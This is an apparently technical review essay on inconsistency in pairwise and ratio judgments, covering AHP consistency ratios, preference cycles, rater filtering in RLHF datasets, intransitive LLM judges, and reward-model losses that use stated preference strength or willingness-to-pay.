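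Judgments can contradict each other only if the comparisons form a loop, and comparisons with a single reference never do. A second reference item creates loops. If two of eight items serve as references, the rater makes 13 comparisons instead of the full 28. Seven are enough to determine the weights, so the second reference adds only six comparisons to magnitude estimation. These six directly test whether the two references lead to the same ratios.

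The analyst can't use the ordinary RI for a table with missing answers, because it has fewer opportunities for contradiction. Ágoston and Csató filled the gaps in random tables with the numbers that made each table most consistent, and found that the RI falls almost linearly with the number of missing answers. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (2025) adds that the RI depends on which pairs the rater compared. Even after a correction for this, the share of random tables that pass the 0.1 cut-off varies with the pattern of comparisons, which is another reason to doubt that the cut-off always means the same thing.

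### Repairing an inconsistent table

In the classical AHP, a high CR is a reason to go back to the rater. Saaty recommended repeating the comparisons, and later methods search for the answers that contribute most to the inconsistency. Bozóki and colleagues find the smallest number of answers that would have to change for the table to pass. They intend this to warn the rater, who may have miswritten a number, and the rater decides whether to change anything. This would be a sensible way to find the one wrong answer in the eight-item example.

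Other methods change the answers automatically. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, cite experiments in which people preferred the weights from their original, inconsistent tables to those from the repaired ones. They also warn that people may change an answer under pressure from the software and end up with a ranking they don't want. Their own method checks each answer as the rater enters it, and is meant to catch contradictions that the CR doesn't detect. For example, in a five-item table with a CR of 0.07, b is rated twice as good as a, and a four times as good as e, but b and e are rated equal. The weights put a above b, even though the rater preferred b, and deleting e reverses their order.

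Recent systems apply the same procedures to language models. Yang and colleagues use them to set weights for a rubric, a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt. A language model compares each pair of criteria twice, once in each order, and outputs only which is more important. If the two answers agree, the pair's entry in the table is a fixed ratio, such as 3. Otherwise it is 1. When the CR is too high, the model compares all the pairs again, given its earlier answers and reasons, and the system keeps the new table only if its CR is lower.

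With a fixed ratio of 3, a clear order of three criteria produces the 3, 3, 3 table and a CR of 0.12. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that the weights still follow the order. But selecting tables by their CR could do harm. If a revision rates the second and third criteria as equally important, the answers become 3, 1, 3 and the CR falls to 0. The system then selects the table with less information. In tests on six sets of human or reference preferences, the revision step raised accuracy by 0 to 1.4 percentage points. Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the cut-off separately for each set, which could explain part of this small gain.

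In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates the relative importance of criteria from 1 to 9. If the consistency ratio (CR) is above 0.15, a program overwrites the ratings that differ most from the ratios implied by the others. If the CR is still too high, the model starts again. The system then combines the AHP score with a score that the model gives directly, weighting the AHP score by exp(−7 × CR). The AHP score therefore gets full weight at a CR of 0 and about half at a CR of 0.1.

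Suppose the model originally rated A at twice B, B at twice C, and C at twice A. Replacing the ratio of A to C with 2 × 2 = 4 makes the table perfectly consistent and puts A first. Replacing the ratio of A to B instead puts B first, and replacing the ratio of B to C puts C first. All three repairs reduce the CR from 0.43 to 0, so the AHP score gets full weight whichever repair the program applies. The CR then measures only the consistency of the repaired table and no longer shows that the model contradicted itself.

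Saaty warned in 1977 that improving consistency doesn't bring an answer closer to the "real" one. A rater can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to perception, like the man who numbered the lifted weights from 1 to 8 and calculated his ratios from the numbers. To judge how reliable a rater is, an analyst should calculate the CR from the first set of answers, before anyone asks for changes, and later repeat some of the questions without showing the earlier answers.

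## Where inconsistency and preference cycles come from

A rater who answers 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 3 for A over C narrowly fails the AHP's consistency check, but the reason can't be determined from the consistency ratio (CR). The rater may have meant to answer 9 to the last question and slipped. They may say 3 whenever one item is clearly better, however much better it is. Or they may have no opinion and have typed a number because the form required one. If the answers were 2, 2 and 1/2, the rater might really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

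One completed table can't separate these explanations. Asking the same questions again usually helps.

| Source of the inconsistency | If the rater answers the same questions again | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Answers vary around a steady value, so averaging them removes most contradictions | Contradictions have no consistent direction |
| Distorted use of numbers | Answers stay much the same, and so do the contradictions | One order-preserving correction to all the numbers removes the contradictions |
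| Preference cycle | The same cycle comes back | No order-preserving correction removes it |
| No settled preference | Answers vary widely | Answers change with the wording or the context |

An order-preserving correction can change a 3 to a 9, but it can't reverse a preference for C over A. A recurring cycle is therefore evidence that an odd way of using numbers isn't the only cause. Random error and the lack of a settled preference are the hardest causes to tell apart, because both make answers vary.

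### Distances from Milan

Bernasconi and colleagues separated random error from distortion in an experiment with 69 economics students in Italy. The students compared the distances of five cities (Turin, Venice, Rome, Naples and Palermo) from Milan. For each of the ten pairs, a student first said which city was farther away, then gave a whole number from 1 to 9 for how many times as far it was. More accurate estimates earned more money. Palermo is 7.1 times as far from Milan as Turin is, so the scale was long enough for the correct answers.

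The researchers fitted this model to each student's answers:

ln a_ij = z + β3·z³ + error, where z = ln w_i − ln w_j

Here a_ij is the stated ratio, w_i and w_j are the distances as the student perceives them, and z is the logarithm of the perceived ratio. If β3 is zero, the student reports perceived ratios directly, apart from random error, as the classical AHP assumes. If β3 is negative, the student understates large ratios. The model approximates the inverse of W, the weighting function that converts stated ratios into perceived ones. It has no constant term because two equal distances should get a ratio of 1, and no squared term because swapping the two cities should turn the answer into its reciprocal.

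Suppose a student perceives the distances exactly as they are on the map and has a β3 of −0.05, a value chosen for illustration. Rome is 3.96 times as far as Turin, and Palermo is 1.80 times as far as Rome, but the student would report these ratios as 3.48 and 1.78. Multiplied together, those answers imply that Palermo is 6.2 times as far as Turin. If asked to compare Palermo with Turin directly, the student would report 4.88, while the true ratio is 7.14. The student's answers are therefore inconsistent even without random error.

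The coefficient on z is fixed at 1, so the model can't detect any distortion that leaves the answers multiplying correctly. For example, if people reported the square root of every ratio they perceived, the fit would give weights that are too close together.

For 47 of the 69 students, the test rejected the hypothesis of undistorted number use at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four such results. Most students understated ratios, more severely as the ratios grew, while only four tended to overstate them. For five students, the fitted curve fell beyond some point, meaning that a larger perceived ratio got a smaller number.

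Bernasconi and colleagues then calculated λmax, the eigenvalue used to compute the CR, for each student's original table, for the table without the estimated random errors, and for the table without the errors or the distortion. Removing the errors lowered λmax only a little. Most of the inconsistency disappeared only when they also removed the distortion. Telling these students to be more careful would therefore have done little to reduce their inconsistency. The researchers suggest warning people that they understate large ratios, or correcting the numbers with the estimated curve.

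The division between error and distortion is less certain. Each student judged each pair only once, and the model estimates four independent weights and β3 from just ten answers, so the fit will attribute some chance variation to β3, though chance can't explain 47 significant results. Rounding may also contribute. A student who knew the map perfectly would have to call Naples 1 times as far as Rome (the true ratio is 1.34), Palermo 1 times as far as Naples, and Palermo 2 times as far as Rome. These answers conflict, but a full table of correctly rounded distances has a CR of only about 0.01. A distance experiment that allowed any number as an answer also gave similar results.

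Questions about distance have true answers, which made it possible to pay people for accuracy and compare the estimated weights with the map. The model doesn't use the map, so a researcher could also estimate β3 for people who judge chatbot replies, but couldn't check whether the corrected weights were closer to the truth. Which of two replies is better may also depend on whether the rater is thinking about accuracy or tone, whereas the distance to a city stays the same whichever aspect of the city a person thinks about.

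### Preference cycles in one person

A rule that sounds reasonable can produce a preference cycle. Suppose someone choosing between gambles takes the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than 5 percentage points. Gamble A pays $5.00 with a 30% chance, B pays $4.75 with a 34% chance, and C pays $4.50 with a 38% chance. This person picks A over B and B over C for the larger prize, but picks C over A because the chances differ by 8 points. Psychologists call such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. A rater comparing replies could produce the same kind of cycle by choosing the better-written one unless the other is noticeably more accurate.

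In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people choose between gambles this way. His main experiment used five gambles, and each of the eight participants saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it in most trials of that pair, then looked for cycles among these preferences.

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the problem with Tversky's method through a story about a student who offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. By Tversky's method, she has a preference cycle. But she always picks the place nearer to her last class, which is in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays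 and a third on Fridays, so on any given day she ranks the three places without contradiction.

They propose a test that allows a person's ranking to change from one occasion to the next, as long as there is a proper ranking each time. The choice probabilities must then satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The advisor passes because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time fails with a total of 1.1, although their majority preferences contain no cycle. They must prefer both A to B and B to C at least 80% of the time, so if they had a proper ranking on each occasion, they would pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

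Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data and to many other studies of people and animals. Violations were about as common as chance would produce in a test at the 5% level. Their model explains the apparent cycles by attributing all variation in choices to changing preferences, with no allowance for errors such as pressing the wrong button.

Birnbaum also considers the evidence for cycles weak, but prefers to estimate slips separately by asking each question twice in a session. Suppose a person's preferences stay fixed during the session and every answer has a 10% chance of being a slip. The two answers to a question will then disagree 18% of the time. Someone whose true ranking is A, B, C will show a cycle 9% of the time in one pass through the three pairs, but will show the same cycle in both passes less than 1% of the time. Seeing a cycle once is therefore weak evidence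 that the person's preferences are cyclic, and seeing it again makes the evidence much stronger.

Even the number of cycles can be a misleading measure of inconsistency. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers higher-numbered shapes among 102 shapes numbered from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle of three shapes, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100 such cycles. In both cases, reversing that one answer would restore a consistent ranking.

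Later experiments have mostly failed to find Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, review six replications and note that the early ones agreed with him but recent research casts doubt on the evidence. According to *Risky decision making*, few people in the recent studies chose as his theory predicts. *Testing Transitivity* explains that researchers usually start with a theory that predicts a cycle and pick items to produce it. If cycles are rare even in these experiments, they are unlikely to be the main cause of inconsistency in ordinary ratings. However, the evidence comes mostly from gambles, and a written answer has more qualities to trade off than a prize and a probability.

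The conclusion also depends on how researchers treat chance variation. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) combines Tversky's eight participants with 18 from Regenwetter and colleagues' own experiment. It finds only 9 of the 26 fully rational by its measure if their observed choice frequencies are treated as exact. But 20 choices per pair are too few to give exact frequencies, and the paper presents the calculation only as an illustration. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) adds that different assumptions about error can lead to the same choice probabilities, so more choices of the same kind may not settle the matter. Response times offer separate evidence. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that, if the noise is symmetric, they can reveal a person's preferences between options the person has never been asked to compare.

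### Preference cycles in a group

Three raters can create a cycle together even if each has a perfectly clear ranking.

| Rater | Cares most about | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | accuracy | A, B, C |
| Ben | brevity | B, C, A |
| Cleo | tone | C, A, B |

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and the three majority preferences form a cycle. The arithmetic is the same as for the advisor, with three people in place of her three teaching days.

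A cycle in pooled data is therefore no evidence that any rater was confused. If each pair goes to a different person, a researcher can't distinguish a disagreement between raters from a contradiction within one rater's judgments. To distinguish them, the researcher needs at least some raters to judge all three pairs, preferably twice.

Ratio judgments can remove a cycle of this kind. Suppose each rater considers their favorite twice as good as their second choice, and their second choice twice as good as their third. The ratios of A to B are 2 for Ana, 1/4 for Ben and 2 for Cleo, which multiply to 1. The same happens for the other two pairs, so the geometric means give a three-way tie. More generally, the geometric mean of consistent tables is always consistent. If Ana instead says "three times" where the others say "twice", A comes first, B second and C third. The result is the same whether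 Ana feels more strongly or just uses bigger numbers, so pooling ratios removes the cycle but raises the problem of comparing raters' scales.

### Answers without a settled preference

Some people answer a question without having an opinion, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated.

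Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two sets of human ratings. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 0–100 ratings of how harmful prompts are. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

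They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, mostly because the exchange seemed too trivial for anyone to have a real preference about it. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings. In one of these, a person gave 47 to a response that only repeated the prompt, but gave the same response 1 on another occasion. The last case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

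This classification is an interpretation, because someone who clicks carelessly through a greeting and someone who has no view about it produce the same scores. The researchers also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so these cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. Estimates of that rate vary widely. In the main analysis, scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical PRISM items. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but far more pairs, they differed by that much in 55% of pairs.

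PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of differently worded prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%, but these percentages come from only three pairs of prompts. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

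### What happened when inconsistent raters were left out

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points. These figures rest on a different measure from the comparison of reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated:

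inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts picked at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. This measure is not an AHP index, because nobody compared pairs of prompts or judged ratios that could be multiplied together.

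The measure also doesn't test whether people would repeat their answers. Suppose a theme has five prompts that range from mildly worrying to appalling. A strict rater who gives them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and rates harmless themes near 0, gets a very low ratio. A more discriminating rater gives the five prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and spreads ratings the same way in every other theme. This person's ratio is close to 1, even if they would repeat every rating exactly next week.

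That may explain part of the main finding. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the pooled ratings too lenient. But strict raters have less room to vary near the top of the scale, so strictness could itself lower the ratio.

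The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by less than that. If the halves are the same size and rate the same prompts, the overall average is midway between them, and the increase is about 6.6 points.

To label the prompts, the researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only the more consistent raters changed the label of 17 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent raters changed 11. The paper doesn't connect these counts to the 18.6%. Removing half the raters at random would probably change some close decisions too, and that comparison would show how many of the changes are related to inconsistency.

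### Removing, weighting or modeling raters

Removing inconsistent raters is most justified when carelessness causes the inconsistency. If someone scores the same fluent reply 90 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday without having changed their mind, a reward model can learn nothing useful from the difference. Removal is also easy and requires no theory of how people use numbers.

If the errors are random, though, giving noisy raters less weight works better than removing them. Suppose two people rate the same quantity with independent errors, with a variance of 1 for one person and 4 for the other. A plain average has an error variance of 1.25, and using only the better rater reduces it to 1. Giving the better rater 80% of the weight and the other rater 20% reduces it to 0.8. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest multiplying each rater's contribution to a reward model's training loss by a reliability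 score. They say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting produces better reward models.

Both methods can skew the labels when inconsistency is linked to raters' opinions. If lenient raters score worse on the index, removing them makes the labels stricter, and giving them less weight has the same effect but is harder to notice. A developer might want stricter labels, but should choose them openly instead of getting them as a side effect of quality control. There is also no obvious cut-off, because the PluriHarms ratios vary continuously, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predict the ratios.

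Raters who misunderstood the task can also pass a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This rater may repeat every answer perfectly and still be rating the wrong thing. Researchers would find the problem only by asking how the rater understood the word, or by comparing the ratings with those of other groups.

Modeling raters means keeping their answers and trying to account for the cause of the inconsistency. Most of the students in the distance experiment used numbers in a distorted but orderly way, so fitting a separate β3 for each student makes more sense than discarding their tables. Raters who disagree because one values brevity and another values accuracy need separate scores for the two qualities. Raters with no preference need a way to say so, because a statistical model can't recover a preference they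 don't have. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly object to treating all inconsistency as noise with a few extra parameters.

All of these models need suitable data. Developers can't estimate a β3 from unconnected pairs or measure random error without repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues chose their two datasets partly because the same person rarely rates the same output twice in more widely used ones. A sensible compromise would be to repeat a small share of the questions for every rater, reword a few others, and include some sets of three items in which each rater judges all three pairs. Developers could then remove raters who fail on obvious questions and use the more elaborate models only for the rest.

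### Inconsistency in language models that act as raters

Language models used in place of human raters also give inconsistent judgments. *CritLens* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to build AHP tables for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, education and health. Of the 117 tables, 67 (57.3%) met the CR cut-off of 0.1. The average CR was 0.105 and the highest was 0.404. The pass rate may overstate the model's consistency, because some groups could have as few as two criteria, and a table comparing two criteria has only one ratio, so it can't be inconsistent.

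We can't tell from the pass rate whether the model was erratic or distorted the 1–9 scale consistently. Repeating the same prompts and fitting a β3 would help distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues instead ran a program that changed the ratios until every table passed, which lowered the average CR to 0.007 but removed the evidence of what caused the inconsistency.

Preference cycles appear when model judges only choose the better of two responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges compare responses from sets of three models, in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4.0% of the instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% whichever models it compared, only slightly below the 25% expected from coin tossing.

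Position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt, was part of the cause. Xu and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results, but some cycles remained. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, no cycles were left among the 20 models they compared.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on sets of four responses. Cycles appeared in 5.0% of the sets for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both judges were far more consistent than random choice, which would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets.

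A low rate of cycles doesn't make a judge accurate. Liu and colleagues tried several prompts on one judge, Qwen3-32B. One gave 85.7% accuracy and cycles in 6.7% of the sets, while another gave 76.8% accuracy and cycles in 2.3%. The more cautious prompts led the judge to declare more ties, which can't be part of a cycle under the paper's definition. A judge that called every pair a tie would produce no cycles but would be useless. Prompt changes had less effect in a trial that *ELSPR* (2025) cites, where six templates brought only limited improvement.

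Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random error. But their model assumes one true ranking and independent errors, so every cycle in it must contain an error. It therefore can't show that a judge's cycles are random. Xu and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and still found cycles. Those judges would probably produce many of the same cycles if asked again, which suggests that stable biases or conflicting criteria cause them.

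Liu and colleagues also trained a language model on the judge's preferences and measured its win rate on Arena-Hard. The win rate was 51.6% when they left the cycles alone, 51.6% when they deleted judgments at random to break the cycles, and 51.0% when they reversed conflicting judgments. Their own method, which keeps only judgments that fit a single ranking, gave 52.9%. They argue that reversal does worse because the conflicting judgments are uncertain rather than backwards. The 0.6-point gap is too small to establish this, given five runs per method and a standard deviation of about one point. Asking the judge about each pair many times and checking which cycles recur would be a more direct test.

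## Training reward models on numerical judgments

Raters often say how strongly they prefer a response, usually by choosing a phrase instead of a number. In the Nvidia dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters called one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and these answers count as strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses only which response the rater preferred and ignores the strength. Developers can change the loss to use both, but each way of doing so assumes something about what the numbers mean.

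### Five ways to use a stated strength

In the table, d is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The ordinary loss is −ln σ(d).

| Method | Loss for one pair | What it assumes about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −ln σ(d − m) | A strength m is a lead of m units of log-odds |
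| Scaling | −m · ln σ(d) | One "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" |
| Soft label | −p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−d) | Each phrase stands for a probability p of choosing the response |
| Ordinal regression | −ln P(phrase, given d) | The phrases are in order, with the same cut-offs for every rater |
| Squared error | (d − w)² | The stated difference w has the same unit for every prompt and rater |

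Meta introduced the margin loss for its Llama 2 models. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.69 and a margin of 3 raises it to 2.13, so using a larger margin when the rater said "much better" makes training push the scores apart harder.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed scaling the loss, which has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times. Suppose three raters say that A is slightly better than B, and a fourth says that B is much better than A. If all four judgments are used as separate training examples, each side has a total weight of 3, and the loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores. Without scaling, the loss would be lowest when A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's, which corresponds to three-to-one odds in favor of A.

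With either loss, if every rater prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, even if every rater said "slightly". The strength ratings affect the size of the gradient for each pair, but they don't set a target for the gap.

Soft labels do set a target for the reward gap. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in which four phrases have probabilities from 0.65 for "negligibly better" to 0.95 for "significantly better". The loss is lowest at a gap of 0.62 for the weakest phrase and 2.94 for the strongest. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that ordinary training has to discard ties. A soft label can represent a tie as a probability of 0.5, with a target gap of zero, but the developer still has to invent the other probabilities.

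Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by using ordinal regression, an established statistical method for ordered categories. Cut-offs divide the possible gaps into ranges, one for a tie and one for each phrase in each direction. The method assumes that a rater perceives the gap with some random error and gives the answer whose range contains the perceived gap. If the cut-offs are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and A leads by 1, the probability that a rater calls A "slightly better" is σ(1.5 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1), or 24%. The same calculation gives 26% for "better", 12% for "much better", 20% for a tie and 18% for a preference for B.

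Training estimates the cut-offs together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "much better" is three times "slightly better". It needs a penalty on large cut-offs, because if the scores fit every label, doubling all the scores and cut-offs lowers the loss. Without the penalty, they would grow without limit.

Squared error makes the strongest assumption. Whitfill and Slocum use it on amounts of money, with the loss (r(y′) − r(y) − w)², where w is what a labeler would pay to replace response y with y′. This loss penalizes a reward gap that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. If several people price the same improvement, the gap that minimizes the loss is the average of their answers, so one extreme answer can change it a lot. For example, nine answers of $1 and one of $50 give a target of $5.90.

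### When raters use different units

Suppose a rater values the reference improvement only half as much as everyone else does. All their numbers will then be twice as high. This doubles the target gaps under squared error, the required lead under a margin loss, and the rater's influence on the reward model under scaling. A rater who answers in phrases might similarly say "much better" where others say "better".

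Whitfill and Slocum deal with such differences by dividing each labeler's numbers by their standard deviation. This works when one person's numbers are a constant multiple of another's. In the next table, three labelers perceive the same four improvements as worth 1, 4, 9 and 16. The first reports these values, the second doubles them, and the third reports their square roots.

| Labeler | Stated numbers | After dividing by the standard deviation |
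|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 0.18, 0.70, 1.58, 2.82 |
| Doubles | 2, 8, 18, 32 | 0.18, 0.70, 1.58, 2.82 |
| Square root | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.89, 1.79, 2.68, 3.58 |

The first two labelers now agree exactly. In their numbers, the largest improvement outweighs three of the second-smallest combined, 16 to 12. In the third labeler's numbers, it is worth less than those three, 4 to 6, and dividing both sides by the same standard deviation can't change that. A reward model trained on the third labeler's numbers would favor the worse option in some trades between prompts.

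Dividing can also erase a real difference, since a rater who happened to get many medical questions may have good reason to name larger amounts than one who got requests for limericks.

Different groups of raters seem to use different units. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor dataset, which contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. One company managed the raters for general, science and programming prompts, and they most often answered that one response was "better" than the other. Another company managed the raters for prompts in languages other than English, and their averaged answers clustered around a tie. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses more alike. If the first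 explanation is right, "better" indicates a smaller difference in quality when it comes from the first company's raters, and a scaled loss gives their judgments too much weight.

Ordinal regression works well despite labeling errors that all raters share. Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one level to imitate poor calibration, then measured the average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels, because the cut-offs had moved to match the labels. But the model uses one set of cut-offs for all raters, so it can't adjust in this way for two companies with different rating habits.

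ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, does not require raters to share a common unit. It sorts each rater's comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to put its reward gaps in the same order. Doubling a rater's numbers or taking their square roots preserves this order, so it does not affect training. For a rater with only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

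They tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 online workers labelled their preferences "slight" or "clear". Using these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry training, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Using the agreement between the four workers who judged each pair raised it more, by 3.0 points. This is a weak test of stated strength, because each worker had only two labels to choose from and their judgments could barely be sorted by strength.

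### Putting a price on an improvement

Money is an attractive way to get numbers with a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for the most they would be willing to pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Zero dollars means the improvement is worth nothing, so zero has the same meaning for every prompt. The unit comes from what else the labeler could buy with the money, so someone who would pay $5 for one correction and $1 for another would give up as much for the first as for five of the second.

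This reasoning assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent, which is reasonable for small sums. The assumption doesn't make dollar values comparable between people, so Whitfill and Slocum still divide by the standard deviation.

Whitfill and Slocum's labelers never actually paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues, which found that hypothetical payments are not very far from real ones. Across 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to real prices was 1.35, although it was far higher in some studies. A 2020 meta-analysis of consumer goods by Schmidt and Bijmolt put the average overstatement at 21%. A uniform 35% overstatement would do no harm, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Overstatement would matter if people exaggerated more for some improvements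 than for others, for instance because paying for a safety warning sounds more responsible than paying for a better joke.

Anchoring is probably the bigger worry, since nobody knows the usual price of a better chatbot answer. In a 2003 experiment, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with digits above the median named prices 57% to 107% higher than the others. Yet nearly all of them would pay more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, so their relative prices were sensible. Later replications found weaker anchoring effects.

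If an anchor multiplies all of a labeler's prices by the same factor, dividing the prices by their standard deviation removes that factor, but this doesn't work if the anchor changes halfway through the job. Whitfill and Slocum also tried a second method, in which labelers valued everything relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1, and they pooled both kinds of number "to maximize sample size". If one labeler used both methods, dividing all their numbers by a single standard deviation can't put them in the same unit.

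### The willingness-to-pay dataset

The dataset contains over 25,000 judgments comparing pairs of responses taken from the website Chatbot Arena and a collection published by Anthropic. The five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers experienced in such work, earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another. They reported that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing a response.

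Some of the valuations look sensible. A labeler valued a full answer to a question about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair of adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family", the better one was valued at only 0.13. After normalization, the pooled numbers formed one smooth peak, so no labeler's unit obviously differed from the others, but the labelers' scales could still have had different shapes.

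Whitfill and Slocum didn't measure how reliable the prices are. Only one labeler priced each pair in the training data, and they report no repeat judgments by the same labeler. On a small separate set, different labelers agreed about 67% of the time, but they don't define agreement, and the figure may refer only to which response was better. A caption mentions a fixed budget for all prompts, but they list that method as future work, so they couldn't have tested whether a larger budget would leave the ratios between prices unchanged.

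To check the quality of the prices, the researchers trained one language model on the choices alone with direct preference optimization (DPO) and another on the prices with cardinal DPO, a version that uses squared error. Each model's probabilities imply a reward for each response. On new pairs, the mean squared difference between the implied reward gap and the stated price was 55.92% smaller with cardinal DPO than with DPO.

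This comparison favors the method trained on prices, and its lower error doesn't have to come from information about strength. Suppose the prices have an average of zero and a variance of 1 (half are negative because the better response comes second in those pairs). Unrelated predictions with the same average and variance have a mean squared error of 2. Predicting zero every time halves the error to 1. A fairer test would first rescale the DPO gaps to best fit the prices, or compare only how well each method ranks the pairs by strength.

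### What training on prices achieved

In the first experiment, labelers compared two models that gave different responses to three prompts. They chose the better response to each prompt, named prices, and said which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum then used DPO and cardinal DPO to set a single number, the weight on each of the two models. Neither method trained on the overall preferences, so these served as a test of the prices.

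Cardinal DPO put more weight on the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, of which Cardinal DPO was right in 91.7% and DPO in 33.3%. These percentages add up to more than 100% because either answer counted as correct when the labeler liked both models equally. They imply 12 such ties, 32 cases in which only Cardinal DPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was right.

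A result of 32 to 4 would be unlikely by chance, and it is the paper's best evidence that stated amounts contain useful information. This evidence has two weaknesses. A labeler who has just priced three improvements can add up the prices and pick the model with the higher total, which would make the prices seem more informative than they are. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded the one with promising results. Repeating the experiment with new labelers, and asking for their overall preference before the prices, would address both weaknesses.

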